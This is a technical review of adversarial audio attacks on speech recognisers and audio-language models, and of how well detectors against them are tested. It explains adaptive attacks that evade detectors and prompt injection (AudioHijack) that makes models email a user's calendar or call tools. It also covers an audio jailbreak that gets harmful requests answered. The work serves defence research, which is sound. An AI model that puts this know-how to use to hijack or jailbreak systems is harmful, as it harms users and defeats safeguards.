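However, the attacker in this test knows about DistriBlock but not about the filter used as the second check, so the recovery is another score against an unaware attacker. An attacker who knew about both would add the filtered transcript to the loss. In WaveGuard's tests, that step raised the largest change to a sample only from 81 to 92 for a simple shelf filter. Noise suppression may be harder to beat, and passing two checks at once may be harder than passing either alone. But the attacker is already using a loud perturbation and has plenty of room to adjust it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded from breaking another defence that combinations of weak defences still appear weak.

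The appendix of the DistriBlock paper also has results that do not fit the paper's conclusion. In one variant, the attacker targeted two of DistriBlock's scores at once and kept the perturbation much quieter. The table gives the segmental SNR of both adaptive attacks, the original attack, and the noisy benign speech used elsewhere in the study. The last column gives the AUROC of a Gaussian classifier on the quieter variant.

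| Recogniser | Original attack | Main adaptive attack | Noisy benign speech | Quieter variant | AUROC on quieter variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, recurrent | 17.8 dB | −1.5 dB | −3.7 dB | 16.0 dB | 0.80 |
| English, recurrent | 14.9 dB | 0.2 dB | 2.8 dB | 14.1 dB | 0.85 |
| English, recurrent with language model | 17.5 dB | 3.8 dB | 2.8 dB | 17.3 dB | 0.87 |
| Mandarin, wav2vec 2.0 | 22.2 dB | −4.3 dB | 5.3 dB | 21.9 dB | 0.52 |
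| German, wav2vec 2.0 | 20.6 dB | −12.1 dB | −2.7 dB | 17.6 dB | 0.44 |
| Mandarin, transformer | 31.9 dB | 1.2 dB | 5.3 dB | 27.6 dB | 0.53 |
| English, transformer | 27.9 dB | 2.0 dB | 2.8 dB | 22.8 dB | 0.76 |

On three recognisers, the quieter variant brought DistriBlock's detection close to chance while lowering the SNR by only 0.3 to 4.4 decibels. The paper gives no results for the filter on these recordings. On the other four recognisers, DistriBlock remained partly effective.

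The table also weakens the claim that people would easily notice the main adaptive attack. On four of the seven recognisers, the attack's recordings were at most about 3 decibels noisier than the benign speech with ordinary background noise, and on two of these they were slightly cleaner. A listener might attribute the noise to a bad microphone or a busy street.

### Whether anyone notices the noise

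In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) start from the view that no defence will stop every adversarial example, because an attacker with full control of the audio can always replace it with a recording of the command itself. They therefore change the recogniser so that an attack has to be audible, rather than trying to flag attacks.

Before recognition, Dompteur removes the inaudible parts of the sound, where masking attacks hide their noise. It computes the hearing threshold H for each frequency k and moment n, and deletes every component whose level S satisfies

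S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ.

A larger margin Φ, measured in decibels, raises the threshold and makes the filter stricter. A second filter keeps only frequencies from 200 to 7,000 hertz. The researchers trained Kaldi from scratch on filtered audio so that it learned to recognize speech without the removed parts. On ordinary speech, the WER was 6.1% with Φ at 0 and 7.8% with Φ at 14, compared with 5.9% for unmodified Kaldi.

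The adaptive attacker had full knowledge of the system and computed gradients through both filters. The attacker tried to make the system transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". The researchers kept the least noisy successful version of each recording.

| System | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, masking attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
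| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's main result is that attacking Dompteur requires an average of 24.3 decibels more noise than attacking Kaldi. That figure is for Dompteur with Φ set to 12, where only two attacks succeeded. With Φ at 0, where all 50 succeeded, the difference is about 5 decibels. The trend is clear and the attacker was capable, but a defender who wants the larger effect has to accept noticeably more transcription errors.

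Eisenhofer and colleagues also ran a listening test with 355 participants recruited online. Each participant heard six sets of clips based on speech, music or birdsong. Every set contained the original, a deliberately poor version, and four adversarial versions, one made against ordinary Kaldi and three against Dompteur. Participants rated each clip's quality from 0 to 100. Which version they heard explained about 76% of the variation in ratings, and listeners could easily tell the adversarial clips made against Dompteur from the originals.

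This shows that people can hear the noise when they compare clips carefully, but not that someone in a kitchen would notice it. The participants had the original for comparison, knew that they were judging sound quality, and listened at a computer through headphones or speakers. Listening tests by Qin and colleagues showed that comparison makes noise easier to notice. People who do notice something odd may also blame the equipment, as many did in the CommanderSong survey.

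The researchers also fed the adversarial audio directly into the recogniser. They expect attacks on Dompteur to be noisier still when a loudspeaker plays them in a room, but they left that experiment to future work. Their expectation is plausible, since other attacks had to be much louder over the air.

Even a clearly audible attack can succeed. If a household hears a burst of hiss from the television and the assistant unlocks the door a second later, hearing the hiss doesn't help them. A file uploaded to a transcription service may have no listener at all. Extra loudness protects people mainly when they are present, find the sound suspicious and can still stop the command, for example because the assistant asks for confirmation. Otherwise, it helps only if other software can tell a loud perturbation from ordinary noise, and the attacker may know about that software too.

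### What a fair test must include

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences. As Hussain and colleagues summarise them, the tester should imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who invents new attacks for each defence. Eisenhofer and colleagues add Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the system. Secrecy offers little protection anyway, since attackers can build a close copy of a recogniser from its answers to their queries. The detector may still make random choices, such as where to cut a recording, but the tester must assume that the attacker knows how it makes them.

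The attack must target everything the company would run. If a filter backs up DistriBlock, the attacker has to optimise against the recogniser, DistriBlock and the filter together. A test that adds a check after the attack is finished does not measure how well the combination would resist an attacker who knows about every part of it.

The tester also has to show that the attack works. One way is to remove the limit on how loud the perturbation can be. An attacker could then simply substitute a recording of the spoken command, so the attack should eventually succeed every time. If it doesn't, its search has failed to find a solution that exists. By this standard, the 0 successes out of 50 against Dompteur show a failure of the attack. At the same setting, Kaldi still transcribed more than 92% of ordinary words correctly, so it would presumably have understood the command if someone had read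 it out. Eisenhofer and colleagues themselves caution that other recordings or new attacks might succeed.

A tester should try more than one way of computing the gradient, as the experiments with WaveGuard and neural codecs showed. Otherwise, the attack should be as simple as possible while still removing whatever obstructs the optimisation, advice that Eisenhofer and colleagues take from recent work on adaptive attacks. Some of the six attack variants tried on DistriBlock used more elaborate penalties and did worse than the basic version.

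An attack should count as successful only if the recording produces the attacker's text and also passes the detector at the threshold used in deployment, with a false positive rate of 1% or lower. The most useful result is the success rate at each level of loudness, because it shows how much louder an attack must be to get past the detector. Tramèr left out detectors evaluated only by AUROC, because AUROC gives no useful bound on robustness, and asked researchers to report how often the whole system gives a wrong answer under attack.

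Tests should also include untargeted attacks. Hussain et al. and Pizarro et al. aimed their adaptive attacks at chosen texts, but an attacker who only wants to make the transcript wrong has an easier task, because any wrong text that stays the same under the detector's transformation will evade detection.

Anyone who claims that a detector makes attacks noticeable should test that claim on listeners who don't expect an attack. The listeners should hear each recording once, through a loudspeaker in an ordinary room, without the original for comparison. Some recordings should be benign speech with an equal amount of everyday noise, to show whether listeners recognise an attack or just notice a bad recording.

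## How detectors fare on unfamiliar attacks and ordinary noisy speech

An attacker who knows nothing about a detector can still evade it if the attack changes the sound or the transcript in a way the detector's designers did not expect. Ordinary speech can trigger a false alarm when it differs from the recordings researchers used to set the detection threshold. False alarms matter more in everyday use because nearly all the audio a recogniser receives is benign.

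### An attack that only removes sound

Temporal dependency detection flags a recording if the transcript of its first half changes when that half is transcribed alone. Abdullah and colleagues tested it on Kenansville, their attack that deletes weak components of the speech. They sent 266 altered and 534 unaltered recordings to Google's speech service and measured an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. Yang and colleagues had reported 0.936 for the attacks they tested.

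The likely reason is that Kenansville damages each part of a recording separately, whereas a Carlini and Wagner example relies on noise spread over the whole clip. The recogniser mistranscribes an altered vowel whether or not the rest of the sentence follows, so both transcripts contain the same mistake. One altered speech sound can also cause errors in later words. Abdullah and colleagues estimate that it affects about seven of the next ten words on Wit, another speech service. But these errors spread only to later words, so any before the cut also appear in both transcripts.

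For 20% of the altered recordings, Google's service returned no text for either the whole recording or the part. The researchers excluded these recordings from the test as a source of bias. Two empty transcripts match perfectly, so the detector would have given these recordings its lowest possible score, and the AUROC would have been between about 0.42 and 0.52 if they had been included. A defender could catch such cases with a separate rule that flags audible speech with no transcript, although the researchers note that an attacker can weaken the attack until some text appears.

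Temporal dependency did better in the DistriBlock tests, where Pizarro and colleagues used the most damaging version of Kenansville.

### Speech rebuilt by a vocoder

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack that generates the whole recording anew. An encoder network E first converts the speech into features that describe the sound in each frame. The attacker changes these features slightly, and a vocoder V, a network that turns features into sound, produces a new waveform:

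x′ = V(E(x) + δ).

The attack applies the change δ to the features, so the waveform contains no separate layer of noise that a filter could remove. It also penalises abrupt changes between frames and any increase in the share of high-frequency energy. Several audio detectors rely on this added high-frequency energy, so they may have less to detect, though a vocoder can leave traces of its own.

Ten volunteers compared original and altered recordings and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they heard the altered recordings without the originals, they found no significant distortion in 92% of them.

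The researchers tested the attack on a small Whisper model with four defences that process the audio or combine several transcripts. The table gives the word error rate on LibriSpeech recordings and includes PGD as an example of an attack that adds noise. The last column shows PVP, which here takes a vote among transcripts made in different number formats.

| Audio | No defence | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP vote |
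|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| Vocoder attack | 75.4% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

The first three defences remove most of the damage from PGD but leave most of the damage from the vocoder attack. Retraining the recogniser on adversarial examples gave a similar result. Four versions of this defence brought the error rate under PGD below 10%, but the error rate under the vocoder attack stayed between 67% and 71%.

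These are error rates after cleaning, and a detector needs something else, namely a difference between the transcripts before and after. The error rates still set limits on that difference. Let E₁ be the word error rate before the defence, E₂ the rate after it, and D the number of word edits between the two transcripts, divided by the length of the true text. By the triangle inequality,

|E₁ − E₂| ≤ D ≤ E₁ + E₂.

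With WaveGuard, D averages at least 45.6% for PGD and at most 11.5% for unaltered speech, so a detector should separate the two easily. For the vocoder attack, D averages at least 18.4%, so WaveGuard keeps some separation on average, though individual recordings may overlap. With AudioPure, D is at least 4.6% for the vocoder attack and at most 10.9% for unaltered speech, so it is unclear from these figures whether a detector would work. Two wrong transcripts often differ, which would help the defender. But if the new waveform resembles other speech sounds, the recogniser may make the same mistakes before and after cleaning.

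*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* applies the same principle to compression. A transformation can only remove changes to information that it discards. A neural codec discards small changes to the waveform but has to preserve its own internal description of the sound, so the attack alters that description. In comparisons at equal SNR, this choice accounted for the attack's resistance to compression.

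### Noise for words not yet spoken

Most attacks need the complete recording before they can compute a perturbation, but an attacker disrupting the transcription of live speech has to produce the noise before hearing the words it will cover. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, the attacker listens for one to four seconds, transcribes that part, and has a language model predict how the sentence will continue. A second network uses the sound and the predicted text to generate noise for the next three seconds. The noise has a hundredth of the speech's power, so it affects the sound like an ordinary added perturbation, although the method of choosing it is new.

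In the strongest case, the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 2% to 35.6%. The same network without text raised it to 15.2%, and an earlier attack on live speech raised it to 12.2%. This result assumes that the noise starts as soon as the attacker stops listening, but the whole process takes about 0.6 seconds. Averaged over the four listening times, the text raised the error rate from 15.6% to 27.9% with no delay, but only from 17.1% to 19.2% with a half-second delay and from 14.2% to 17.0% with a one-second delay. The prediction also does not have to be right, since replacing it with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words usually weakened the attack. This suggests that the network does not use the text simply as a forecast of what the speaker will say.

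The paper leaves defenders who adapt to the attack for future work, but some of its results bear on detection. A small Whisper model's error rate under attack stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. By the same inequality, the transcripts of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 must differ by at least 30% in the strongest case, compared with at most about 6% on unaltered speech, so comparing these two recognisers should expose the attack. Temporal dependency is a poorer choice because the first seconds contain no noise. If the detector cuts the recording there, it compares two transcripts of untouched speech.

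### When only a few letters change

Suppose someone says "do not unlock the door" and an attack makes the recogniser output "do now unlock the door". The two sentences have opposite meanings but differ in only one of 22 characters, a CER of 0.045. The thresholds that Hussain and colleagues chose for WaveGuard are far higher, between 0.26 and 0.48.

A better transformation would not solve the problem. Even if it restored the original sentence perfectly, the two transcripts would differ only by what the attack changed, here one character. Imperfect restoration can increase the distance, but only through errors that the transformation also causes in benign speech. By the inequality above, D can never exceed E₁ + E₂, and E₁ is small when an attack changes little. Lowering the threshold enough to catch one wrong character would flag a large share of ordinary recordings.

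The same limit applies to methods that compare recognisers or segments, and it helps explain WaveGuard's lower scores on universal perturbations. DistriBlock does not compare texts, but Pizarro and colleagues suggest a similar reason for its poor results on the genetic attack.

A defender could compare the actions that the transcripts would trigger, instead of counting the letters that differ. "Unlock" and "do not unlock" lead to different actions, so the assistant could ask the user to confirm the command. It would also ask when the recogniser makes ordinary mistakes with names and numbers, so users would have to confirm more commands.

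### Sound played through the air

Playing audio through a loudspeaker adds echoes and distortion that make some attacks fail. To test the vocoder attack, researchers altered 100 sentences from three speakers, played them indoors and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered recordings played the same way. Protopopov's targeted attack on wav2vec 2.0, described earlier, succeeded far less often and took 11.5 hours to compute. The difference is expected because the vocoder attack is untargeted, so any wrong transcript counts as a success. Neither experiment included a detector.

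WaveGuard comes closest to testing a detector on adversarial audio played over the air. It used examples designed for simulated rooms but did not play them in a real one. An adversarial recording that still works after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone has in effect already survived one transformation, so it may be more likely than an uploaded file to survive the detector's transformation too. Benign speech passes through the same room, so a defender would also have to set the detection threshold using speech recorded there.

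### Noise, accents and short commands

Pizarro and colleagues give the fullest account of how detectors perform in ordinary noise. They added simulated room echoes and sounds from a collection of 929 background recordings to the speech. This raised the Italian recogniser's word error rate from 15.7% to 31.7%. DistriBlock's AUROC fell only slightly, but they do not report the effects of echoes and background noise separately.

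The target was a false positive rate of at most 1%, but temporal dependency wrongly flagged 9% of Italian speech, 6% of English speech on one recogniser and 4% on another. Noise flooding wrongly flagged 5% of Italian speech. The Italian recogniser had the highest transcription error rate of the seven recognisers, which suggests that people whom a recogniser understands poorly will set off more false alarms. The pattern isn't consistent, though. Temporal dependency raised almost no false alarms on the German recogniser, which had the second-highest error rate.

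Much less is known about how accents affect detectors. Tests of WaveGuard, DistriBlock and MVP-EARS report results for whole collections of recordings, not for separate accents. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, wav2vec 2.0 got 2% of words wrong on LibriSpeech audiobooks and 26% wrong on Common Voice, whose volunteers have more varied accents and equipment. Accent is only one cause of the gap, since this recogniser was trained to transcribe using LibriSpeech. The gap matters for detectors that assume benign speech gives stable transcripts. When a recogniser gets one word in four wrong, many of its choices are probably between near-equal alternatives, and a slight filter can change them.

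An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of commands from nine-tenths of its users and 5.5% from the rest, its overall rate is 1%. At 20 commands a day, users in the first group would have a command refused about every ten days, and those in the second more than once a day. People with strong accents, speech impairments or noisy homes are most likely to be in the second group, and they already have to repeat themselves more often.

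A fixed threshold also flags harmless slips in short commands, while it lets an attacker change several words in a long recording. Suppose a mild filter turns "lights off" into "light soft". That is three edits in ten characters, so the CER is 0.30, which is above the lowest of WaveGuard's thresholds. The same three edits in a 60-character sentence give a CER of 0.05.

Routine audio processing can cause false alarms too. *Proteus* (2026) applied chains of ordinary edits to speech and tested a commercial synthetic-speech detector on the results. The edits made genuine speech look fake far more easily than they made fake speech look genuine. In one chain, automatic gain control, which evens out loudness, moved the detector's score by 0.13, and the MP3 compression that followed moved it by another 0.51. Phones and calling apps regularly apply both. A defender who added such a detector to catch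 vocoder attacks would probably also get its false alarms. An attacker could deliberately trigger them until the owner gets tired of refused commands and switches the detector off.

### A hundred false alarms for one attack

Suppose a service receives 10,000 recordings and one of them is an attack. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% produces on average

1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones.

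If one recording in 10,000 is an attack and the detector labels about 99% of recordings correctly, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. Real attacks may be much rarer than one in 10,000, which would make the share of genuine alarms even smaller.

Raising the true positive rate would hardly help, because even a detector that caught every attack would raise 100 false alarms for every true one. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one benign recording in 11,000.

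The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A hundred false alarms in 10,000 commands may be acceptable if the assistant only asks "did you mean to unlock the door?", but they are unacceptable if the service blocks the account or sends the recording to an employee. A company could also run the detector only on commands that spend money or open locks. This would reduce the number of false alarms and probably raise the share of alarms caused by real attacks, since attackers are more interested in such commands.

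### What 100 recordings can show

Researchers often test false alarms on about 100 benign recordings. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent recordings is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 100, the result is 2.95%. At 95% confidence, a detector that raises no false alarms on 100 benign recordings could therefore still have a true false positive rate of about 3%, or 300 false alarms in 10,000 recordings. The table shows how many benign recordings a tester would need to rule out higher rates, even if the detector flagged none of them. It assumes one attack in 10,000 recordings and a true positive rate of 90%.

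| False positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 recordings | Share of alarms that are genuine | Benign recordings needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% | about 30,000 |

Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard on 100 benign recordings, and Pizarro and colleagues tested DistriBlock on 100 per recogniser. Zeng and colleagues tested MVP-EARS on 2,400, and the best version raised one false alarm. That is a rate of 0.04%, consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. The larger test provides much stronger evidence about false alarms than the other two, but only for audiobook speech like that in the test.

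Tests contain so few adversarial examples because computing one for a longer clip can take up to an hour. Testers only have to transcribe benign recordings, yet tests contain few of those too. To check their recognisers, Pizarro and colleagues transcribed complete test sets of 2,620 recordings in English, 7,176 in Mandarin, 12,444 in Italian and 15,415 in German. If they had also run the detector on all the German recordings and found no false alarms, they could have ruled out a false-alarm rate above 0.02%.

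The AUROC adds to the problem, because it averages over all false positive rates, including rates too high for any product. For example, two very different detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.99. The first gives 98% of attacks a higher score than any benign recording and scores the remaining 2% at random. The second gives 1% of benign recordings a higher score than any attack and ranks everything else perfectly. With a threshold that allows no false alarms, the first catches 98% of attacks and the second catches none.

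Recent work has changed this practice only in part. In their 2026 tests of PVP, Pizarro and colleagues used newer recognisers but still compared detectors by AUROC, with 100 or 200 benign recordings and as many adversarial ones. WaveGuard's published scores are for DeepSpeech and Lingvo, which few people would choose for a new product. Research on speaker verification offers a better example, as *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate chosen in advance.

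The main papers on detectors each use their own mix of recordings, attacks and recognisers, although a shared robustness benchmark exists for recognisers, *Speech Robust Bench* (2024). As a result, the reported AUROC of temporal dependency is 0.936, 0.953, 0.783 or 0.527, depending on the paper and the attack, and a new detector can look better just because its test was easier.

A shared test would also need a fair way to match attacks in strength. SNR works for added noise but means little for speech that a vocoder has generated from scratch. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* instead uses programs that estimate how good speech sounds to listeners. It rejects any version of an attack that scores below a minimum quality and keeps the most damaging of the rest. Detector tests could use the same rule, though the paper cautions that automatic scores do not fully capture what people notice.

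### What detection costs to run

Reported times are hard to compare because they come from different hardware, so the number of transcriptions is a fairer measure. DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds per recording on an ordinary processor in the WaveGuard tests, while the recognisers in the DistriBlock tests took between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

| Method | Transcriptions per recording | Other work or measured time |
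|---|---|---|
| DistriBlock | 1 | About 0.02 seconds on a graphics card |
| Query monitoring | 1 | Comparison with 75 stored fingerprints |
| Temporal dependency, cut at half | 1.5 | – |
| MVP-EARS, one added recogniser | 2 | 0.065 seconds when both run at once |
| WaveGuard | 2 | 0.001 to 0.8 seconds for the transformation |
| PVP | 3 | – |
| Gradient-based detector (Zong and colleagues) | 5 | One gradient computation |
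| Dropout uncertainty | 50 | – |

DistriBlock added less than 1% to the processing time of the slow Italian model but 11% to that of the fast Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 model. When WaveGuard's two transcriptions run in parallel, mel inversion adds about 22% to DeepSpeech's processing time and 14% to Lingvo's, while quantisation adds almost nothing.

A company could avoid most of the second transcriptions by running DistriBlock on every recording and WaveGuard only on those DistriBlock flags. Transcribing 10,000 recordings a second time with DeepSpeech would take about seven hours of processor time. If DistriBlock flagged 1% of them, transcribing only those again would take about four minutes. WaveGuard would also clear some of DistriBlock's false alarms, but probably fewer than the two error rates suggest, because a noisy recording that makes the recogniser uncertain is also likely to be transcribed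 differently after filtering. However, WaveGuard would not check any attack that DistriBlock missed.

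## Whether the methods carry over to Whisper and audio-language models

Researchers designed most of these detectors for recognisers such as DeepSpeech and Lingvo, which only transcribe speech. OpenAI's Whisper was trained on a much larger and more varied collection of audio, and it can transcribe many languages or translate them into English. Most detectors can at least run on Whisper because it still produces a transcript. An audio-language model takes in sound and text together and then answers a question, continues a conversation or calls another program. It often produces no transcript, so many detectors have nothing to compare.

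### Sounds that mute Whisper

Whisper outputs one token at a time and stops when it outputs a special end-of-text token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a 0.64-second sound that acts as an audio version of this token. When they put the same sound at the start of different recordings, Whisper output nothing in more than 97% of cases. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes universal sounds that make Whisper translate speech it should transcribe. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, studied attacks that suppress only part of the transcript.

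The results in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* suggest that WaveGuard works here, even though on DeepSpeech it was weaker against universal perturbations than against targeted attacks. The table gives the word error rate of a small Whisper model on LibriSpeech for the muting sound and for two refinements of PGD, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, which smooth the gradient so that the perturbation is less specific to one model.

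| Attack | No defence | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 79.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7% | 39.2% | 32.3% | 27.3% | 76.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |

These are error rates after cleaning, not detection rates, but the triangle inequality again gives a lower bound on how much cleaning changes the transcripts. With WaveGuard, the transcripts of muted recordings change by at least 92% on average, and those of unaltered recordings by at most 11.5%. A detector that compares transcripts from before and after cleaning should therefore catch muting easily. For VMI-FGSM, the lower bound on the average change is only 23.5%, which leaves much less room for a threshold. In all these tests, the attacker did not take the defence into account when preparing the audio.

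PVP, which compares transcripts made in different number formats, looks like a poor choice against muting. Its vote still gets 79.5% of the words wrong, so in most recordings at least two of the formats probably return nothing and therefore agree. Temporal dependency has the same weakness, because a muting sound at the start leaves the transcripts of both the first half and the whole recording empty. Transcribing the second half by itself would expose the attack. DistriBlock would have almost nothing to average, because Whisper stops after one or two tokens. Nobody appears to have tested temporal dependency or DistriBlock on muted recordings, so these points about them are inferences from how they work.

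The rule suggested earlier for Kenansville, flagging audible speech that has no transcript, would catch muting but not the partial suppression that Wong and Shen describe. Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing with several diverse models, since their sound works only on Whisper. The second model shouldn't be another version of Whisper, because Raina and colleagues were also able to compute sounds that muted more than one version.

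Whisper can also cause false alarms because it often invents text when a recording contains no speech. Aparin and colleagues found that the small model did this on 73% of such recordings and the large model on 87%. Little in the audio supports the invented text, so a mild filter may well change it, and a detector that compares transcripts would then mistake a harmless recording, such as one of a running tap, for an attack. A defender can avoid some of these false alarms by first checking that the recording contains speech. Aparin and colleagues also reduced the two rates to 14% and 27% by adjusting the model's activations while it ran.

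### Models that answer instead of transcribing

Some voice assistants still pass a separate recogniser's transcript to a language model, and every method described so far applies to them. In an end-to-end audio-language model, the sound reaches the language model directly, as tokens from a fixed list, continuous features, or both.

The attacker's aims change too. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else alters a recording that the user asks the model to summarise or identify, so that the model does something the user never asked for. This is closer to the attacks on home assistants that most detectors were meant to stop, except that the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask.

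Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, showed that an attacker can control a model's response without knowing the user's request. Their attack, AudioHijack, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, makes the model respond with a text or command of the attacker's choice. It disguises the perturbation as room echo and shifts the model's attention (the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the next token) towards the recording and away from the user's request.

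The researchers tested 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, from claiming that the recording is empty to emailing the user's calendar to a stranger. They report average success rates of 84% to 94% for five of the six kinds. The sixth involved calling other programs, which only three of the models could do, and its averages ranged from 79% to 96%. SpeechGPT was much harder to hijack, with success rates of 15% to 42%. The researchers attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in similar models. Voxtral-Mini sent the calendar in only 59% of trials, largely because it often asked the user to confirm before sending an email.

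The attacker needs the model's weights, but this is a limited obstacle because companies publish the weights of some models and sell access to closely related ones. The researchers sent recordings that had worked on their own copies to three commercial models. Depending on the misbehaviour, 53% to 98% also worked on Microsoft's Phi-4 model and 52% to 97% on Mistral's smaller Voxtral model. On the larger Voxtral, which has the same audio encoder as their local copy but a different language model, the range was 14% to 65%.

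In a statement to IEEE Spectrum, quoted by the technology news site Futurism, Microsoft said that the study had tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions" and that the company offers tools developers can use to add further protection to their applications. Mistral did not respond. Microsoft's description is fair, since the researchers called the models directly and defined the models' tools themselves. But its statement leaves the defence to application developers, who often cannot see a hosted model's attention weights or full token probabilities.

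### What stopped AudioHijack and what did not

Chen, Wang and colleagues put a warning with examples of injected audio into the model's instructions. The attacks' success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. They then tried four detectors.

| Detector | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The model judges whether its answer fits the request | Caught 28%; 4% false positives |
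| Masking | Change in token probabilities when part of the audio is missing | AUROC 0.71 to 0.85 |
| WaveGuard's transformations | Change in token probabilities after the transformation | AUROC below 0.6 |
| Attention | Weight on the recording minus weight on the request | Precision 98%; recall 93% |
| Attention, adaptive attacker | The same | Precision 90%; recall 69% |

Self-review almost never caught refusals to help or false claims that the recording was empty, because both look like ordinary answers. It caught openly malicious behaviour more often.

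The masking detector hides some of the audio tokens and measures how far the model's output changes,

D = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p),

where p and q are the output distributions before and after masking. Its equal error rate was between 21% and 36%, so at that threshold it would wrongly flag at least one benign recording in five. Masking fewer tokens worked better. The researchers explain that the models are overconfident on the adversarial audio, so hiding part of it makes little difference. DistriBlock relies on the opposite pattern, in which a forced transcript leaves the recogniser uncertain. That pattern came from attacks that stop as soon as the target text wins, and it may not hold for an attack that also has to work with unfamiliar requests.

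The researchers changed two things when they tested WaveGuard, and they think both contributed to its poor result. They attacked with simulated echoes instead of added noise, and they replaced the distance between transcripts with a change in probabilities. They think the transformations fail to remove the echo and the probabilities are unstable in any case. They also left out mel inversion, the transformation that best withstood an adaptive attacker in the tests on DeepSpeech. An AUROC below 0.6 is low enough to rule out this version of WaveGuard, but it doesn't show whether transformations can work on these models.

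The attention detector is the one clear success. For each response, it subtracts the attention on the user's request from the attention on the recording in every part of the network, reduces the results to a few numbers, and draws a straight boundary between benign and adversarial cases. If the test contained equal numbers of both, the precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 2%. When the researchers changed the attack to shift the model's attention less, the share that the detector missed rose from 7% to 31%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. The boundary comes from AudioHijack examples, so the detector might miss an attack that works without shifting attention.

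### Comparing answers and actions

The methods that compare texts carry over least well to audio-language models. Such a model normally picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same benign recording can give "the speaker recommends index funds" and "she suggests putting money into index funds". The character error rate between them is far above any threshold in WaveGuard. A defender can switch off the randomness, but slightly filtering the audio could still change the wording.

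Commands to other programs are easier to compare because they have a fixed format, with a name and a few values. If a request to summarise a podcast produces a command to send an email, and the command disappears when the audio is filtered, that is strong evidence of an attack. If the perturbation survives the filter, both runs produce the same command and comparing them doesn't reveal the attack. A rule that a request for a summary may never send email would block the email in both cases, without any analysis of the sound. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested neither defence, but Voxtral-Mini's tendency to ask for confirmation had a similar effect.

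Cross-checks between models should carry over better if the defender compares the models' actions instead of their wording. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that their attack does not yet transfer well between different families of models. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models that process video as well as sound. Its audio perturbation made one such model change up to 96% of its correct answers, but transfer to other models was limited, and Whisper failed mainly when the perturbation was loud. The second model in the cross-check should have a different audio encoder, because so many attacks carried over to the larger Voxtral.

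Temporal dependency is a poor fit for these models. If a user asks for the main point of a ten-minute recording, the correct answer for the first half can differ completely from the correct answer for the whole. An attacker also doesn't need to alter the whole recording. Chen, Wang and colleagues hijacked the smallest model 89% of the time by altering only 30 seconds of a ten-minute clip.

### Whether filters and codecs still help

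Checks on the sound itself are the easiest to move to a new system because they don't need a transcript or access to the model. Some evidence suggests they could still work on audio-language models. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines AdvWave-P, a jailbreak that adds noise to spoken requests. It made Qwen2-Audio comply with 76.7% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 0.8% for the unaltered recordings. Removing the highest of eight frequency bands from the added noise cut this to 5.4%, and removing other bands often had a similar effect. The attack evidently depends on noise across much of the spectrum, so a filter or codec that disturbs part of it may be enough to turn a harmful answer back into a refusal. EnCodec's success against another such attack, described earlier, supports this.

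However, the researchers could subtract noise from a single band because they had the original recording. A defender has only the mixture, and a filter removes speech along with the noise. An attacker can also prepare for the filter. In a small test with 20 requests, Chen, Kim and colleagues recomputed the noise using only a random half of the time and frequency points, and the jailbreak worked 86% of the time on average. When they confined the noise to one or two bands, the jailbreak worked only 0% to 40% of the time.

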